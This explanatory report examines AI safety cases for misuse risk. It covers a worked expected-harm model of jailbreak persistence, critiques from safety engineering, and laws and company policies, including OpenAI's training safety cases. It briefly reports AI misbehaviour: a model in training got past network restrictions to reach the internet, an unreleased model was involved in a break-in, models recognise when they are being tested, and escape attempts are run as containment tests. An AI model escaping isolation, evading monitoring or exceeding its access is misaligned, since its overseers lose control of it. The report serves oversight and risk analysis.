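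Attackers give up after 3 months on average. If they are equally likely to quit in any month, the share still working after *t* months is e^(−*t*/3). About 0.03 percent would finish without the assistant, 13.5 percent with the unguarded assistant and 1.8 percent with the guarded one. The expected damage is $0.2 million per year without the assistant and $9.2 million with the guarded one, so the uplift is $9 million. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $67.5 million. If the limit is $10 million, the developer can release the guarded assistant.

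The table shows what happens to the $9 million when one input at a time is wrong by a factor of two:

| Input | Assumed value | Uplift per year if wrong in the dangerous direction | Uplift per year if wrong in the safe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | 6 months | $24.7 million | $1.1 million |
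| Average time before giving up | 3 months | $58.5 million | $0.2 million |

The uplift depends most on how long attackers persist. If they gave up after 6 months on average instead of 3, it would be six and a half times as high, nearly what it would be without safeguards under the original assumptions. Even an average of 3.1 months would take it past the $10 million limit. That is about three days longer, and nobody can estimate attackers' persistence that precisely.

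The average time people persist before quitting is also not enough to determine the uplift. Suppose the average for 100 people is 3 months. If 90 quit after one month and the other 10 carry on for 21 months, all 10 would finish with the guarded assistant and none without it, so the uplift would be $50 million. If 95 quit after one month and the other 5 carry on for 41 months, the uplift would be zero, because those 5 would finish even without the assistant.

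### The inputs that no test supplies

Red-teaming measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and capability evaluations help experts estimate how much a model without safeguards speeds up the attackers' work. Experts use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and their chance of success without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues' outline of the finished argument lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence that these estimates are cautious.

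The red team's figure is also partly a guess. Active participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme spent, on average, the equivalent of a few working days attacking its classifiers, but the invented example requires an estimate of what people could achieve in months. The developer has to extrapolate that estimate from its testers' shorter efforts.

Clymer and colleagues also list six assumptions behind their formula and admit that some are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a helpful chatbot could encourage people who would never have tried without it. Another is that attempts are independent, although one attacker can post a jailbreak for others to use. Their remedy is to choose cautious values, but they warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf". Cautious choices compound, so doubling the attempts, the damage and the persistence together raises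 the uplift in the example from $9 million to $234 million.

The developer must also decide which other tools to assume attackers would have without its assistant. If attackers could switch to a rival chatbot that also cut the work to 12 months, the guarded assistant would add nothing, and the developer would pass because of its rival's weak safeguards. Some companies' policies rule out this argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. These baselines instead overstate the risk the assistant adds, because they count harm that people could do with another chatbot anyway.

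### When the argument stops being true

A safety case written before release describes the jailbreaks known at the time. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and the developer to keep recalculating the risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

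They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is soon enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers who no longer had to get around the safeguards still had to do the rest of the work. A month would be too long for an attack that takes only days. They also accept that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers can cause serious harm.

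The month begins when the developer notices the problem, and noticing it can take longer than fixing it. OpenAI took about eight weeks after its first warning sign to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and a jailbreak that spreads privately could go unnoticed for just as long.

### The objection from safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the verification that goes with them. In safety engineering, a safety case concerns a particular system in a defined setting, and regulators often rely on it when approving the system. It must show that the system meets an existing limit on risk. For example, engineers rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The highest rating allows at most one failure in 10,000 occasions,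 and the lowest allows one in ten.

Khlaaf and West adopt the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, that technical experts should calculate a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it. AI companies now do both. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set a target, when a safety case is meant to show that a system meets one. They also object to promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody can verify them without a number or a definition.

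They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red-teaming has come to mean searching a model for harmful outputs, which leaves out detection and response. GAO's covert test of four chatbots was closer to the older meaning because it also showed how the companies responded.

Clymer and colleagues' proposal meets some of these objections. It has a defined attacker, a numerical limit and a test of account bans. But the limit is a variable, *T*, which each developer sets, perhaps by putting a number on the risk levels in its own policy. Khlaaf and West's point about who decides therefore still applies.

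Engineering ratings would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. Engineers can estimate how often a machine's parts fail by running enough trials. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent trials without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. But someone may then find a jailbreak that works almost every time, as researchers did with DeepSeek's model, and the earlier trials would not have measured that risk. Khlaaf and West, whose main concern is military AI, could reasonably see this as an argument for keeping such models out of weapons and critical infrastructure.

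Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument makes it easier for critics to find weak premises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In the worked example, a critic can see that the result depends on attackers giving up after three months and ask where that figure came from. A company that reports only that "our testers did not succeed in two weeks" gives the critic much less to question.

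This is a good reply as long as critics can see the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and no one knows whether an argument can be defended until someone has challenged it. Safety engineers do this by adding "defeaters", claims that would undermine the case if true, and then trying to answer them. Publishing a single figure such as $9 million could do harm, though, because it looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Clymer and colleagues call their own version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

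### What laws and company policies ask for

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the text METR quotes, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law does not specify how demanding this part of the framework must be.

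The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must base the levels on what models can do, and they may add estimates of risk. A company could use an expected-harm figure like Clymer and colleagues', but this measure does not require one. Like the passage from SB 53, it lets the company decide how much harm is acceptable.

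OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that independent evaluators test the company's safeguards. Under the European rules, OpenAI also commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. However, a six-monthly review can compare predictions with outcomes only if someone has recorded both.

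The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This distinction matters because an unreleased model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The companies' own policies mostly tie safeguards to capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and before release it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and it needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The version of Anthropic's policy that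 METR examined likewise matched each capability threshold with required safeguards meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Anthropic has since replaced that version.

METR found nine elements that recur in the policies of the twelve companies. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, which guards against weak capability tests. METR's list has no separate element for testing safeguards against realistic attackers or for comparing forecasts with what happened after release, although an individual policy may require either.

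### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases earlier, before anyone outside the company can use a model. In August, it had put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

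In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

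The guidelines ask for evidence on three safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should test the isolation by having versions of the model from the same training run attack it. These versions are more realistic attackers than an older model. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set rates at which this would block the run.

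Another staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, it must publish its findings.

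The dissenting report serves much the same purpose as an engineer's defeaters, and the rule about pausing means the argument can fail. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. Clymer and colleagues did not want even a tester to own shares in the developer, and these reviewers decide whether the company may continue training its next product. Auditors and the board's safety committee can examine the case, which helps, but the reported guidelines do not give them a veto. As 卜 and The Indian Express describe them, the guidelines also contain no estimate of expected harm or limit on it, and they do not cover the release of the finished model, only its training.

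The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had begun to use safety cases by November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape from its isolated systems.

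OpenAI has been less consistent about who outside the company should be able to reject its arguments. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company on 9 September that it wanted mandatory national safety regulation in the United States. Two weeks later, it proposed international technical standards that would cover, among other things, whether safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend these standards as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval. Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

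By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that companies be required to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what part governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could give companies a common risk limit to use in their safety cases, but it would be judging the safety cases of the companies that founded it.
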